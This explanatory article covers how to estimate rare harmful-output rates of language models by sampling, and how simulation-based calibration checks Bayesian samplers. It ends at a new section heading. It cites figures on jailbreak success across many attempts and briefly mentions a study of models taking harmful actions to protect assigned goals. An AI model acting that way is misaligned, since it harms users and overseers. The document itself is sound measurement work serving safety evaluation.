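# Checking that sampling-based AI evaluations estimate the distribution they claim to

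## What does a sampled safety estimate claim, and what can make it wrong?

Sampling-based evaluation estimates how often an AI system does something by running the system many times and counting. Safety researchers use it to estimate how often a language model gives harmful answers, how likely an attacker is to succeed within a given number of attempts, and how likely a very rare failure is. They have to count because a language model's output is random, so the model may refuse a prompt the first time and answer the same prompt fully the second.

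A sampled safety estimate is a claim that a named model, given certain prompts under certain settings, produces a certain kind of output with a certain probability. This is a claim about a probability distribution, called the target distribution. A count of outputs supports the claim only if the outputs came from the target distribution or the evaluator corrected for the difference. Statisticians who depend on simulation have long faced the same problem. They call a procedure meant to draw from a stated distribution a sampler, and they have developed tests that show when a sampler fails to do so.

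### How a model gives an answer a probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The software draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y = (y₁, …, y_L) to a prompt x is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

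If three successive tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.02, the three-token string has probability 0.009.

This gives the exact probability of any single answer, but a safety question concerns a whole class of answers. A judge, which is a classifier and often another language model, marks each answer as harmful or not, and the probability of harm is the sum of p(y | x) over every answer marked harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls this sum the query risk of the prompt. There are too many possible answers to compute the sum directly, so evaluators estimate it by sampling. Even for GPT-2 Small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) counts about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences.

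### Decoding settings are part of the distribution

The software may change the network's probabilities before drawing from them. Temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one, so values of T below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. Top-k truncation keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Greedy decoding, or temperature zero, always takes the most probable token.

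Suppose that at temperature 1, a model's first token starts a refusal with probability 0.99 and a harmful answer with probability 0.01. With the same weights, the probability of starting a harmful answer falls to about 0.0001 at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 0.028 at temperature 1.3. At temperature 1 with top-p set to 0.9, it is zero, because the refusal token's probability already exceeds 0.9 and top-p excludes the other token.

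The effect of decoding settings on measured safety varies between models. In *SafeChain* (2025), the safety score of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model fell from 30% to under 20% as temperature rose to 1.2, while top-p and top-k made little difference. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports unsafe-answer rates for one OLMo model of 3.0% at temperature 0.7, 3.4% at 1.0 and 8.3% at 1.3. The rate fell to 5.7% at 1.6, but the output had degenerated by then, so the drop is not evidence of safety. *Code Red!* (2025), a study of harmful programming requests, used an optimiser to search for the most harmful decoding settings on ten models and found that the settings made little difference. The search took only ten steps per model to cover four settings, so this result is weak reassurance. An evaluator can't know in advance how sensitive a model will be, so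 a safety claim has to name the decoding settings used.

Some evaluators avoid the issue by decoding greedily. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a Bengali safety benchmark, ran all 18 of its models at temperature zero, citing earlier work in which changing only the decoding settings moved open models' safety rates from near zero to over 95%. That choice is legitimate, but it measures a different distribution from the one users get at temperature 1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a small example of the difference. Suppose a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right on each one is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Its average score at temperature 1 is 2/3. With greedy decoding, the model always answers correctly when that chance is above one half and never when it is below, so its average score rises to 3/4.

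With rare harms the gap is far wider. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models, once greedily and then 10,000 times each at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked identical under greedy decoding, each giving a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples, Llama had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once, and Qwen 63.9%. (These percentages count requests with at least one harmful answer, so they do not mean that 74% of Llama's answers were harmful.)

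### Estimand, estimator, bias and variance

In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) borrow terms from clinical-trial guidelines to distinguish such quantities. The estimand is the exact quantity to be estimated. The estimator is the rule that turns samples into a number, and the estimate is that number. They define an estimand by four choices: the population it covers, how the data are acquired and handled, the metric, and how the metric is aggregated. For query risk, the population is one prompt's possible answers, the data are samples drawn at stated decoding settings, the metric is the judge's verdict, and the aggregation is a plain average.

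An estimator's bias is the difference between its average over many repeated runs and the estimand. Its variance is how widely single runs scatter around that average. Mean squared error, the usual measure of total error, is the variance plus the square of the bias. An unbiased estimator is correct on average at any sample size, while a consistent one converges to the right value as the number of samples grows but can still be biased at a finite size.

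An estimator can be unbiased and consistent and still give a poor estimate in every run. Suppose an event has probability one in a billion, and an evaluator draws 10,000 answers and reports the share of hits. This estimator is unbiased and consistent, and its average over all runs is correct. But about 99,999 runs out of 100,000 return zero, and the remaining run returns one in 10,000, which is too high by a factor of 100,000.

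Binette and Reiter found something similar when they compared two models that predict California house prices. They used cross-validation, which scores a model on data held out from its training. The estimates were almost unbiased for both models, yet the worse model scored better in 75.3% of repetitions.

### Prompts, answers and attempts

Chance enters a safety figure through the choice of prompts and again through the answer sampled for each prompt. Miller separates the two. If an evaluator draws n prompts and samples K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

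(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt ÷ K) ÷ n

Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term. In Miller's worked example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. Compared with one answer per prompt, two answers cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. The evaluator also can't treat the K × n answers as independent draws, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other.

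The quantity being estimated determines whether the error bar should include the variance between prompts. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population the questions represent. The estimates of the two can be nearly the same but have quite different intervals.

An evaluation can sometimes avoid the randomness of sampling an answer by reading the token probabilities directly. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) does this for scenarios with two labelled options, rescaling the two labels' probabilities to sum to one. The rescaling excludes every other response, so the result describes a model that must pick one of the two labels.

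If each attempt at the same request succeeds independently with probability q, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. For q = 0.001 and N = 1,000, that is 63%. The attack success rate at N attempts, or ASR@N, is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. It can't be calculated by putting the average q into the formula, because q can vary between requests. Suppose half the requests have q = 0.002 and the other half have q = 0. The average is still 0.001, but ASR@1,000 is only 43%, because attempts on the second half never succeed.

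### Counting, and what it costs

The plain estimator of query risk is the number of harmful answers divided by the number of samples, n. If the samples are independent and the true probability of a harmful answer is p, the estimator's standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples give an estimate of 0.001 with a standard error of about 0.0003. The textbook 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, giving a range of 0.0004 to 0.0016. The "95%" means that if the procedure were repeated many times, 95 in 100 such intervals should contain the true value.

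The textbook interval relies on a normal approximation that fails when hits are few. With no hits at all the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a point and seems to show certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated evaluations with known answers and found that nominal 95% intervals of this kind held the truth only 92.5% of the time even with 100 items. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one based on the Beta distribution. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is also valid, though usually wider than necessary. For ten hits in 10,000 it runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018. (Angell and colleagues print the upper limit as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, a slip, since that lies below the estimate itself.)

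Seeing no harmful answers in a sample still gives an upper bound on their probability. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing none in n samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, the rule of three. Zero harmful answers in 10,000 samples therefore give a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the query risk. The upper end of a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is a little higher, at 3.7 in 10,000. Medical researchers use the same rule for drugs, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* pairs it with a question that also applies to AI evaluations: how thorough were the methods used to detect the event?

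An upper bound of 3 in 10,000 still allows many harmful answers at the scale of deployment. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations of thousands of examples with deployments that may process billions of queries a day. If the true rate were at that bound, one billion queries of the tested kind would produce 300,000 harmful answers.

Drawing more samples to tighten the estimate soon becomes impractical. When p is small, the standard error divided by p is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of hits. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 hits however rare the event is, which means about 100/p samples.

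| True probability | Expected hits in 10,000 samples | Chance of no hits in 10,000 | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | practically none | 10⁴ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 10⁶ |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 99% | 10⁸ |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001 | 99.999% | 10¹¹ |

At a thousand answers a second, the sampling in the last row would take a little over three years for a single prompt. Researchers therefore use estimators that need fewer samples, such as importance sampling, which draws from a second distribution where the event is common and reweights the results.

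### Where a claim can fail

Chance aside, a sampled safety estimate can be wrong in several places:

- The evaluator may have sampled a different model, or the right model under different decoding settings, from the one in the claim.
- The sampler may be biased, so that its draws do not follow the distribution it is supposed to produce, for instance because of a fault in the serving software.
- The estimator may be unstable, with rare, enormous errors that a typical run gives no sign of.
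- The judge may miss harmful answers or flag harmless ones.
- The prompts may differ from those that the claim covers, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording alone can move query risk by several orders of magnitude.

A narrow confidence interval doesn't protect against any of these problems. Its width depends only on the number of observed hits and the number of samples, which don't show where the samples came from or whether the judge was right. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 4% and the judge misses a quarter of them, so the evaluator sees 3%. With 1,000 samples, the 95% interval runs from 1.9% to 4.1% and includes the true rate. With 100,000 samples, it narrows to between 2.9% and 3.1% and excludes the true rate.

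Some large surveys had this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined a Facebook-based survey with about 250,000 responses a week. The survey overestimated first-dose vaccination by 17 percentage points, despite a tiny margin of error, and was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people would have been. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median sample of 25,000 was off by 37 points on average, compared with 14 points for a survey with a median sample of 2,700.

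AI evaluations show the same effect. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports simulations in which ordinary confidence intervals captured the true value less often as the number of test items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the error due to the choice of judge and prompt did not shrink. Messing also had three models judge 141 pairs of prompts and answers from a safety benchmark. Disagreement between the judges over particular items accounted for 44% of the total variance, and ordinary 95% intervals covered the truth only 80% of the time. Adding judges and counting their disagreement raised coverage to 93%. Even the wider interval reflects only errors on which the judges differ, so a kind of harm that all three overlook would not widen it.

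## What does simulation-based calibration check, and how does it work?

A sampler can run without errors and produce plausible numbers while drawing from the wrong distribution. Statisticians developed simulation-based calibration (SBC) to detect this. The tester picks parameter values at random, simulates a dataset from each, runs the sampler on every dataset, and records where the value that generated the dataset falls among the sampler's draws. If the sampler is correct, every position is equally likely.

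### Prior, likelihood and posterior

SBC comes from Bayesian statistics, which describes an unknown quantity by a probability distribution. Take a prompt whose query risk θ is unknown. The prior is the distribution that describes θ before any data arrive. The prior Beta(1,1), for instance, spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 1. An evaluator then samples n answers and finds k of them harmful. The likelihood is the probability of that result for each possible θ, and for independent answers it is proportional to θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k). Multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution of θ in the light of the data y:

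p(θ | y) = p(θ) p(y | θ) / p(y)

With a Beta(a, b) prior, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Three harmful answers in 20 therefore turn Beta(1,1) into Beta(4,18). Its mean is 18%, and 95% of its probability lies between 5% and 36%, a range called a 95% credible interval. Unlike a confidence interval, this range has a 95% probability of containing this particular θ, provided that the prior was right.

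Few models have such a convenient formula. If every prompt in a benchmark has its own θ, and the θs share a distribution that is also unknown, the posterior has hundreds of dimensions and is not a standard distribution. Statisticians then use software to draw from it, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes each new draw by randomly modifying the previous one. If the code has a bug, or the posterior has a shape that is hard to sample from, the draws can follow a different distribution, and the software will still report a mean and an interval.

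### The algorithm

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, gave the test its present form:

1. Draw a true value θ* from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset y using θ*.
3. Run the sampler on y and collect L draws of θ.
4. Count how many of the L draws are smaller than θ*. This count is the rank of θ*, a whole number from 0 to L.
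5. Repeat many times with a fresh θ* and y, and check whether the ranks are spread evenly over 0 to L.

*Simulation-Based Calibration*, a chapter in the user's guide to Stan, a widely used program for fitting Bayesian models, gives an example with a true value of 1.01 and draws of 1.07, −0.32, −0.99 and 1.51. Two of the draws are smaller than the true value, so its rank is 2.

For a model with several parameters, the tester makes a separate histogram of ranks for each parameter. The tester can also rank any other single number computed from the parameters, such as the ratio of two of them. The ranked number is called the test quantity, and in later versions of SBC it can also depend on the data.

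### Why the ranks are uniform

The true value is itself a draw from the posterior, because the joint probability of a parameter and a dataset factors in two ways:

p(θ) p(y | θ) = p(y) p(θ | y)

The simulation follows the left side, drawing the parameter first and then the data. The right side describes the same pairs in the opposite order, with a dataset drawn first and then a parameter from that dataset's posterior. If we simulate 21,000 evaluations of 20 answers each, with the true rates drawn from Beta(1,1), every count of harmful answers from 0 to 20 is equally likely, so about 1,000 evaluations will have exactly three. The true rates in those 1,000 evaluations are distributed according to the posterior for that count, Beta(4,18).

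A correct sampler draws from that same posterior. Given the data, then, the true value and the L draws are L + 1 independent draws from one distribution, and nothing marks out the true one. It is as likely to be the smallest as the second smallest or the largest, so every rank has probability 1/(L + 1). That is so for each dataset, and therefore for all of them together. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, argue in roughly this way. Talts and colleagues get there by an integral. Let u be the share of the posterior that lies below θ*. For a continuous parameter u is uniform between 0 and 1, and the number of draws below θ* is binomial with probability u, so

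P(rank = r) = L! / (r! (L − r)!) × ∫₀¹ u^r (1 − u)^(L−r) du = 1/(L + 1)

The ranks would be just as uniform under a prior with a different shape, such as one concentrated near zero, as long as the tester simulates from the same prior that the sampler assumes.

A parameter that takes only a few values will often equal some of the draws, while a continuous rate almost never will. When they tie, counting only the smaller draws pushes the ranks down even if the sampler is perfect. Modrák and colleagues fix this by choosing the rank at random among the tied positions.

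SBC compares the true value with the posterior draws separately for each simulated dataset. A related check pools the draws from all the datasets and compares the pool with the prior, which it should follow. Modrák and colleagues point out that the two checks are sensitive to different errors, but some accounts present SBC as the pooled check. ArviZ's *Simulation-based calibration checking*, a guide from a Bayesian software project, describes the final step as comparing the posterior with the prior. However, a single posterior doesn't need to resemble the prior. For example, Beta(4,18) is very different from Beta(1,1).

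### One replicate, then a thousand

Suppose step 1 produces a true rate of 0.12 and step 2 produces 3 harmful answers in 20. A correct sampler then makes 99 draws from Beta(4,18). About 24% of that distribution lies below 0.12, so the expected rank is about 24, with a standard deviation of about 4.

Now suppose the code has a bug and counts every answer twice. It treats the data as 6 harmful answers in 40 and draws from Beta(7,35), whose standard deviation is about 30% too small. About 22% of this distribution lies below 0.12, so the expected rank is about 21. A tester who saw only this replicate couldn't tell the buggy program from the correct one.

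A thousand replicates are easily enough to distinguish the correct program from the buggy one. If we group the 100 possible ranks into ten bins of ten, the correct program puts about 100 replicates in each bin. The buggy program puts close to 180 in each of the lowest and highest bins, and only about 73 in each of the two middle bins. Its posteriors are too narrow, so the true value falls at the edge of the draws too often.

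This test can run on a laptop. *Simulation Based Calibration*, in the documentation for RStan, Stan's R interface, gives a few lines of code for the same model with ten trials per dataset and 500 replicates of 1,000 draws each.

### Why recovering one known value proves little

Programmers often test a sampler by choosing one true value, simulating one dataset, and seeing whether the posterior lands near the truth. Talts and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Their model has a parameter μ with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and one observation y that is normal around μ with variance 1. Take μ = 0 as the truth, and suppose the simulated observation is 2.1, which is unusual but not freakish (a value at least that far from zero turns up about 4% of the time). The correct posterior has mean 1.05 and variance 0.5, so the truth lies about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. Now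 let faulty code use a variance of 10 in both places. The posterior mean is still 1.05 but the variance is 5, and the truth is less than half a standard deviation away. The faulty program appears to have recovered the truth better than the correct one. (The paper mistakes the variance of 0.5 for the standard deviation and puts the truth more than two standard deviations out. The argument works either way.)

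SBC would quickly detect the faulty version. Its draws are spread more than three times too widely, so the true value would nearly always be near the middle of them. More than half of the ranks would fall in the middle fifth, and the lowest and highest tenths would be almost empty.

A real program can pass the one-truth test in the same way. *Simulation-based calibration checking in model development workflow* (Modrák, 2022) builds a model in which each count comes from one of two groups. On the first simulated dataset for Modrák's second attempt, every estimate was within one posterior standard deviation of its true value. But the four Markov chains had settled in different regions of the parameter space, because swapping the two groups' labels left the likelihood unchanged. Modrák found the cause after running the program on ten more datasets.

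People disagree about how harshly to judge the one-truth test. In the blog post *better check yo self wreck yo self*, Simpson (2018), one of Talts's co-authors, says that recovering parameters from simulated data "literally checks nothing". A reader replied that such runs catch plenty of bugs in practice. The reader is right about crashes and gross errors, but a successful recovery is still very weak evidence that the posterior is right, because a posterior that is far too wide will include almost any true value.

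### Reading a rank histogram

The shape of the histogram shows how the draws are wrong. Each fault in this table is a change to the code that fits the query-risk example. The simulated data still come from the correct model.

| What the fitting code does | Its posterior for 3 in 20 | Rank histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | Beta(4,18) | Flat |
| Counts every answer twice | Beta(7,35), too narrow | U shape: too many extreme ranks |
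| Halves both counts | Beta(2.5,9.5), too wide | Hump: too few extreme ranks |
| Assumes a Beta(1,3) prior | Beta(4,20), too low | Slope rising to the right: too many high ranks |

The rank histogram tilts in the opposite direction to the error, because when the draws are too low, the true value is above most of them and gets a high rank. The same shape can have several causes. Talts and colleagues produced a U-shaped histogram without any sampling error by simulating a regression slope from a prior with standard deviation 10 and fitting it with a prior of standard deviation 1.

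Even a correct sampler produces uneven bars. With R replicates, the count in any one of the L + 1 ranks is binomial, with R trials and probability 1/(L + 1). Talts and colleagues shade the middle 99% of that distribution. For 1,000 replicates in ten equal bins, the band runs from about 76 to 125. A correct sampler will still put about one bar in a hundred outside the band, so one such bar in a histogram of a hundred doesn't indicate a problem.

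Binning makes the histogram less detailed but also less noisy. Without it, the expected count for each of the 100 ranks in the query-risk example would be only ten replicates, and the band would run from roughly 3 to 19. The dip in the middle of the double-counting histogram, at about 7 per rank, would fall within that band. Talts and colleagues recommend around 20 replicates per bin. They also suggest choosing L so that L + 1 divides easily into bins, for example 1,023 draws instead of 1,000.

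Too few replicates can leave a sampler's calibration very uncertain. Modrák ran ten datasets through the next version of his mixture model and discarded two because the sampler had reported problems. (Discarding datasets is legitimate if the decision depends only on the simulated data and not on the true values, though the test then covers only the kind of data that remain.) The histograms for the other eight looked fine, but with so few datasets, the true coverage of one parameter's 90% credible interval could have been anywhere from 40% to 93%.

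Small errors are easier to see in a cumulative plot, which counts the ranks at or below each value and subtracts the count expected if the ranks were uniform. A slight excess across many neighbouring ranks accumulates in this plot. Talts and colleagues applied SBC to INLA, a fast approximation to the posterior, on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. With 1,000 replicates, every histogram bar stayed inside the band, but the cumulative plot showed slightly too many low ranks.

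Testers can also compute a p-value from the chi-squared statistic, which sums (observed − expected)² / expected over the bins. If the sampler is correct, the statistic should exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time. With the double-counting bug, the two end bins alone contribute more than 100. The test is worse at finding subtle faults because it ignores the order of the bins, so it treats a smooth slope like the same bars shuffled at random. Talts and colleagues found that it did poorly on their examples and preferred looking at the plots. Recent users tend to combine methods. *Amortized Transport-Map Likelihoods for Hierarchical Inverse Problems with Application to Wetting* (2026) applies three tests to each parameter's ranks: chi-squared on ten bins, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap in the cumulative plot, and a test with bands that the whole cumulative curve should stay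 inside. It also tightens the significance threshold in proportion to the number of parameters, because testing more parameters makes false alarms more likely.

### Thinning correlated draws

The proof assumes independent draws, but successive MCMC draws tend to be close together, so they often all fall on the same side of the true value. Ranks then pile up at 0 and L even when the chain targets the right posterior, and a tester could mistake the spikes for overconfidence.

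The usual remedy is thinning, which means keeping only every tenth draw, for example. To decide how many to drop, the tester estimates the chain's effective sample size, which is the number of independent draws it is equivalent to. If ρ₁, ρ₂, … are the correlations between draws one step apart, two steps apart and so on, the effective sample size of M draws is about M / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)). If the correlation is 0.8 at one step and shrinks by the same factor at each further step, the correlations sum to 4, and 900 draws have an effective sample size of about 100. Keeping every ninth draw gives about 100 nearly independent draws.

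Discarding draws to reduce their correlation helps at the extremes. A commenter on Simpson's post had asked why it helps at all, since a true value at the 13th percentile of 10,000 draws will still be near the 13th percentile of 100. With 900 independent draws, the true value should be lower than all of them in only one of every 901 replicates, on average. This will happen far more often if the draws are correlated, so a flat histogram is no longer the right comparison.

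If the spikes survive thinning, the chain probably isn't exploring the whole posterior. Talts and colleagues demonstrate this failure on a standard model of test coaching in eight schools. With the model in its usual form, Stan's sampler has trouble reaching the region where the schools hardly differ, and its draws of the between-school spread come out too large. Rewriting the model in a mathematically equivalent form gave a flat rank histogram. A similar experiment in Stan's guide uses 200 simulated datasets instead of 10,000. There the spread looks well calibrated but the effect for the first school is clearly wrong, so a tester who had looked only at the spread would have passed the sampler. The spread may look fine because a histogram of 200 ranks could easily miss a moderate bias, though the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

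### How the test developed

Geweke (2004), in *Getting it right*, proposed an earlier test that also uses the two ways of factoring the joint distribution. One program draws parameters from the prior and then data given the parameters. A second program alternates between updating the parameters with the sampler under test and simulating new data from those parameters. If the sampler is correct, both programs produce the same joint distribution, so averages computed from the two should agree. Geweke used the test to find and correct errors in two published articles.

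Alternating like this magnifies small errors. *Testing MCMC code, part 2* (Grosse, 2013) gives the example of a bug that makes the noise variance 1% too large. Nobody would notice the bug on real data, but in Geweke's test the next dataset comes out 1% too noisy, the sampler adds another 1%, and the variance soon explodes. Grosse calls the test the gold standard, but warns that it doesn't show where the bug is. The second program can also take a long time to converge, because the parameters and the data each limit how far the other can move.

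Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006), in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, pointed out that Geweke's test has another drawback. It requires changing the software to redraw the data at every step, which is impossible with some packages. They proposed running the unmodified software on many simulated datasets. For each dataset, they computed the quantile q of the true parameter value, which is the fraction of draws below it. They converted each q to the corresponding standard normal value, squared it, and added up the results. If the software is correct and the number of draws is very large, the total follows a chi-squared distribution. Without squaring, quantiles clustered near both 0 and 1 could cancel out and hide an error.

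Cook and colleagues then planted bugs in a program for a model with six groups of observations, and 20 simulated datasets were enough to find them. When the code used the total number of observations in place of each group's own number, every parameter failed the check badly. When it used the wrong prior variance for the overall mean μ, the failures were concentrated in μ and a ratio involving it, which pointed to the faulty lines.

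Even so, the 2006 test could flag correct code. Its quantiles become uniform only as the number of draws goes to infinity. With L draws, q can take only L + 1 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/L, and a value of exactly 0 or 1 corresponds to an infinite point on the normal curve. A histogram of q can also look uneven when the sampler is correct. Suppose L is 100 and the histogram has 20 equal bins, with boundary values going to the lower bin. The first bin then covers six possible values (0 to 0.05) and each of the others covers five, so even a perfect sampler puts 20% more values in the first bin than in each of the others, on average. Correlated draws add more spikes.

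In *Cook et al spike at 0*, a thread on the Stan forum, a user reported an unexplained spike at zero on models as simple as a linear regression. The user first suspected a rounding fault in R, then an error in how the simulation drew positive numbers. Participants eventually reproduced the spikes without Stan by simulating noisy quantiles and rounding them to a thousand steps, so the fault was in the test rather than the sampler.

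Talts and colleagues repaired the 2006 method by keeping the ranks as whole numbers, comparing them with a discrete uniform distribution, which is exact for any L, and thinning the draws. They compared the two methods on a linear regression for which Stan is known to be extremely accurate, simulating 10,000 datasets and taking 100 draws for each. The histogram of 2006-style quantiles departed strongly from uniform, while the SBC histogram stayed within its band. The comparison slightly disadvantages the older method, because it leaves out a correction for quantiles of 0 and 1 that Cook's software included but the 2006 article did not describe. However, Talts and colleagues know of no proof that quantiles corrected this way follow the right distribution, whereas the ranks have been proved to be uniform.

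The new test also detected a real fault on the same regression. ADVI, a fast method that approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, drastically underestimated the slope. ADVI's draws are independent, so correlation between them could not explain the failure.

### What a pass covers

Uniform ranks mean that credible intervals of every width contain the true value as often as they should, on average over parameters drawn from the prior and data simulated from the model. A pass therefore requires agreement among the code that simulates the data, the code that defines the model for fitting, and the algorithm that draws from the posterior. As Modrák and colleagues explain, a failure shows that at least one of these doesn't match the others, but can't by itself show which. A tester who trusts two of the three can attribute the failure to the third.

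SBC uses no real data. A sampler for the simple query-risk model can therefore pass SBC and still give wrong estimates for the actual system if a language model's answers to a prompt are not independent or the judge mislabels some of them.

The test averages over the prior, which matters in a safety setting. Under Beta(1,1), only about 10 of 1,000 replicates have a true rate below 1%, so the test gives very little information about how the sampler behaves when harm is rare. One option is to use a prior concentrated on small rates for both simulating and fitting. Another is posterior SBC, a newer variant that ArviZ's guide recommends when the prior is so broad that it generates unrealistic data. The tester first fits the model to the real data and draws the true values from that posterior instead of the prior. The tester then simulates new data, refits the model to the real and simulated data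 together, and ranks the true values as before.

SBC measures miscalibration without correcting it, which is why Modrák and colleagues add the word "checking" to its name. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) uses the same kind of simulation to adjust the intervals. The main drawback of SBC is computing time, since a test with 1,000 replicates requires fitting the model 1,000 times. The fits can run in parallel, though, and Talts and colleagues' examples took at most a few hours on computing clusters. Researchers have also begun to run SBC on Bayesian models of AI behaviour. For example, *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) uses 999 replicates to test a model of language models' choices.

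## Which faults does simulation-based calibration miss, and which other tests find them?

The best-known fault that SBC misses is a sampler that ignores the data. Suppose the fitting code for the query-risk example never reads the 20 answers and always returns 99 draws from the prior, Beta(1,1). The tester drew the true rate from the same prior, so every rank among those draws is equally likely. The histogram stays flat however many replicates the tester runs, even though the draws carry no information about the prompt.

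The fault appears when the tester groups the replicates by dataset. When 3 of the 20 answers are harmful, the true rates average 18%, so their ranks average about 18 out of 99. When 17 are harmful, the ranks average about 81. These deviations cancel, as they do for every other pair of counts that adds up to 20. Modrák and colleagues proved that if a sampler gives the wrong distribution for a test quantity and the ranks are still uniform overall, the ranks must be non-uniform for some subset of the datasets, with the other datasets cancelling the deviation exactly.

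### Test quantities that use the data

A tester could check each subset of datasets separately, but each check would have few replicates, and running many checks would produce many false alarms. Modrák and colleagues instead choose test quantities that depend on the data as well as the parameters, so that deviations from different subsets add up. In the query-risk example, the tester could rank θ when ten or fewer answers are harmful and −θ when more are. The sampler that returns the prior would then produce too many low ranks in both halves of the data.

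The likelihood is a more general choice. In the replicate with a true rate of 0.12 and 3 harmful answers, the likelihood, θ³(1 − θ)¹⁷, is higher than at the true rate only for θ between 0.12 and about 0.18. About 93 of 99 prior draws fall outside that range, so the true rate has a rank of about 93, compared with about 68 under a correct sampler. The true rate also ranks near the top in most other replicates, because the data are usually more likely under the true rate than under a random one. With a correct sampler, the ranks would be uniform over many replicates.

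In principle, data-dependent quantities can expose any error. Modrák and colleagues proved that the ratio of the correct posterior density to the sampler's density has uniform ranks only if the two densities agree. Evaluators usually can't compute this ratio because it requires the correct posterior. But the likelihood is often a large part of the ratio, and for a sampler that draws from the prior, ranking by either gives the same result.

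Modrák and colleagues measured how many simulations it takes to detect a faulty sampler by ranking the likelihood, using a model with two unknown means, a correlation of 0.8 and three observations. When the sampler returned the prior, a handful of simulations were enough. When it ignored only the first observation, about 20 were enough. When it ignored one of 20 observations, the joint likelihood of all the data showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the ignored observation alone revealed the fault quickly. A tester who suspects an indexing bug should therefore rank the likelihoods of single data points too.

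Another of their samplers had the right distribution for each mean but left out the correlation between the means. Both means passed the test, but their sum, difference and product failed, and the joint likelihood failed soonest. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, also warns about this limit of ranking parameters one at a time. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* ranked its parameters that way, so it claims calibration for each parameter separately but not for the joint posterior.

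Other quantities sometimes reveal a fault sooner than the likelihood does. Modrák and colleagues also tested code, adapted from a discussion among Stan users, for sampling four probabilities in increasing order. In one version, an exponent was off by one. This error affected the prior, so the smallest probability and the prior density exposed it quickly, while the likelihood took much longer. Their default is to rank every parameter and the joint likelihood, plus a few quantities that matter for the application. Adding more quantities leaves each test with less power, because the results must be corrected for the number of tests.

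### Letting a classifier find the test quantity

A tester can try to learn the density ratio that Modrák and colleagues identified as the ideal test quantity. In *Discriminative Calibration*, Yao and Domke (2023) simulate parameters and data as in SBC. They pair each dataset with its true parameter value, labelled 0, and with each of the sampler's draws, labelled 1. They then train a classifier on some of the simulations and use it to predict the labels in the rest. If the sampler is correct, no classifier can do better than guessing. The best possible classifier computes a function of this density ratio.

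To get a p-value, the tester shuffles the labels within each simulation many times and counts how often the classifier does as well on shuffled labels as on the real ones. The p-value is valid for any number of simulations and any classifier, though a poor classifier makes the test less likely to find a fault. The classifier's score also gives a lower bound on the divergence between the two posteriors, a measure of difference that is zero only when they agree. Users of an approximate sampler already know that it is imperfect and want to know by how much, which SBC's p-values don't measure.

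In Yao and Domke's experiments on a normal model with slightly wrong means or variances, the classifier test always had more power than SBC, and sometimes as much as SBC with ten times the simulations. However, their classifier used the sampler's density as an input. MCMC doesn't supply that density, so the classifier's advantage may be smaller with MCMC.

Statistical power matters most when simulations take a lot of computation. In Yao and Domke's cosmology example, each simulated dataset took around 5,000 processor hours. They tested neural networks that approximate the posterior for three versions of the model, using 2,000 simulations for each. The estimated divergences ranged from 0.013 to 0.076, on a scale where 0.69 means no overlap. All were clearly above zero, and averaging five networks reduced the divergences. A test that only accepts or rejects would have rejected all the networks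 without showing how much their errors differed.

### Faults at the data actually observed

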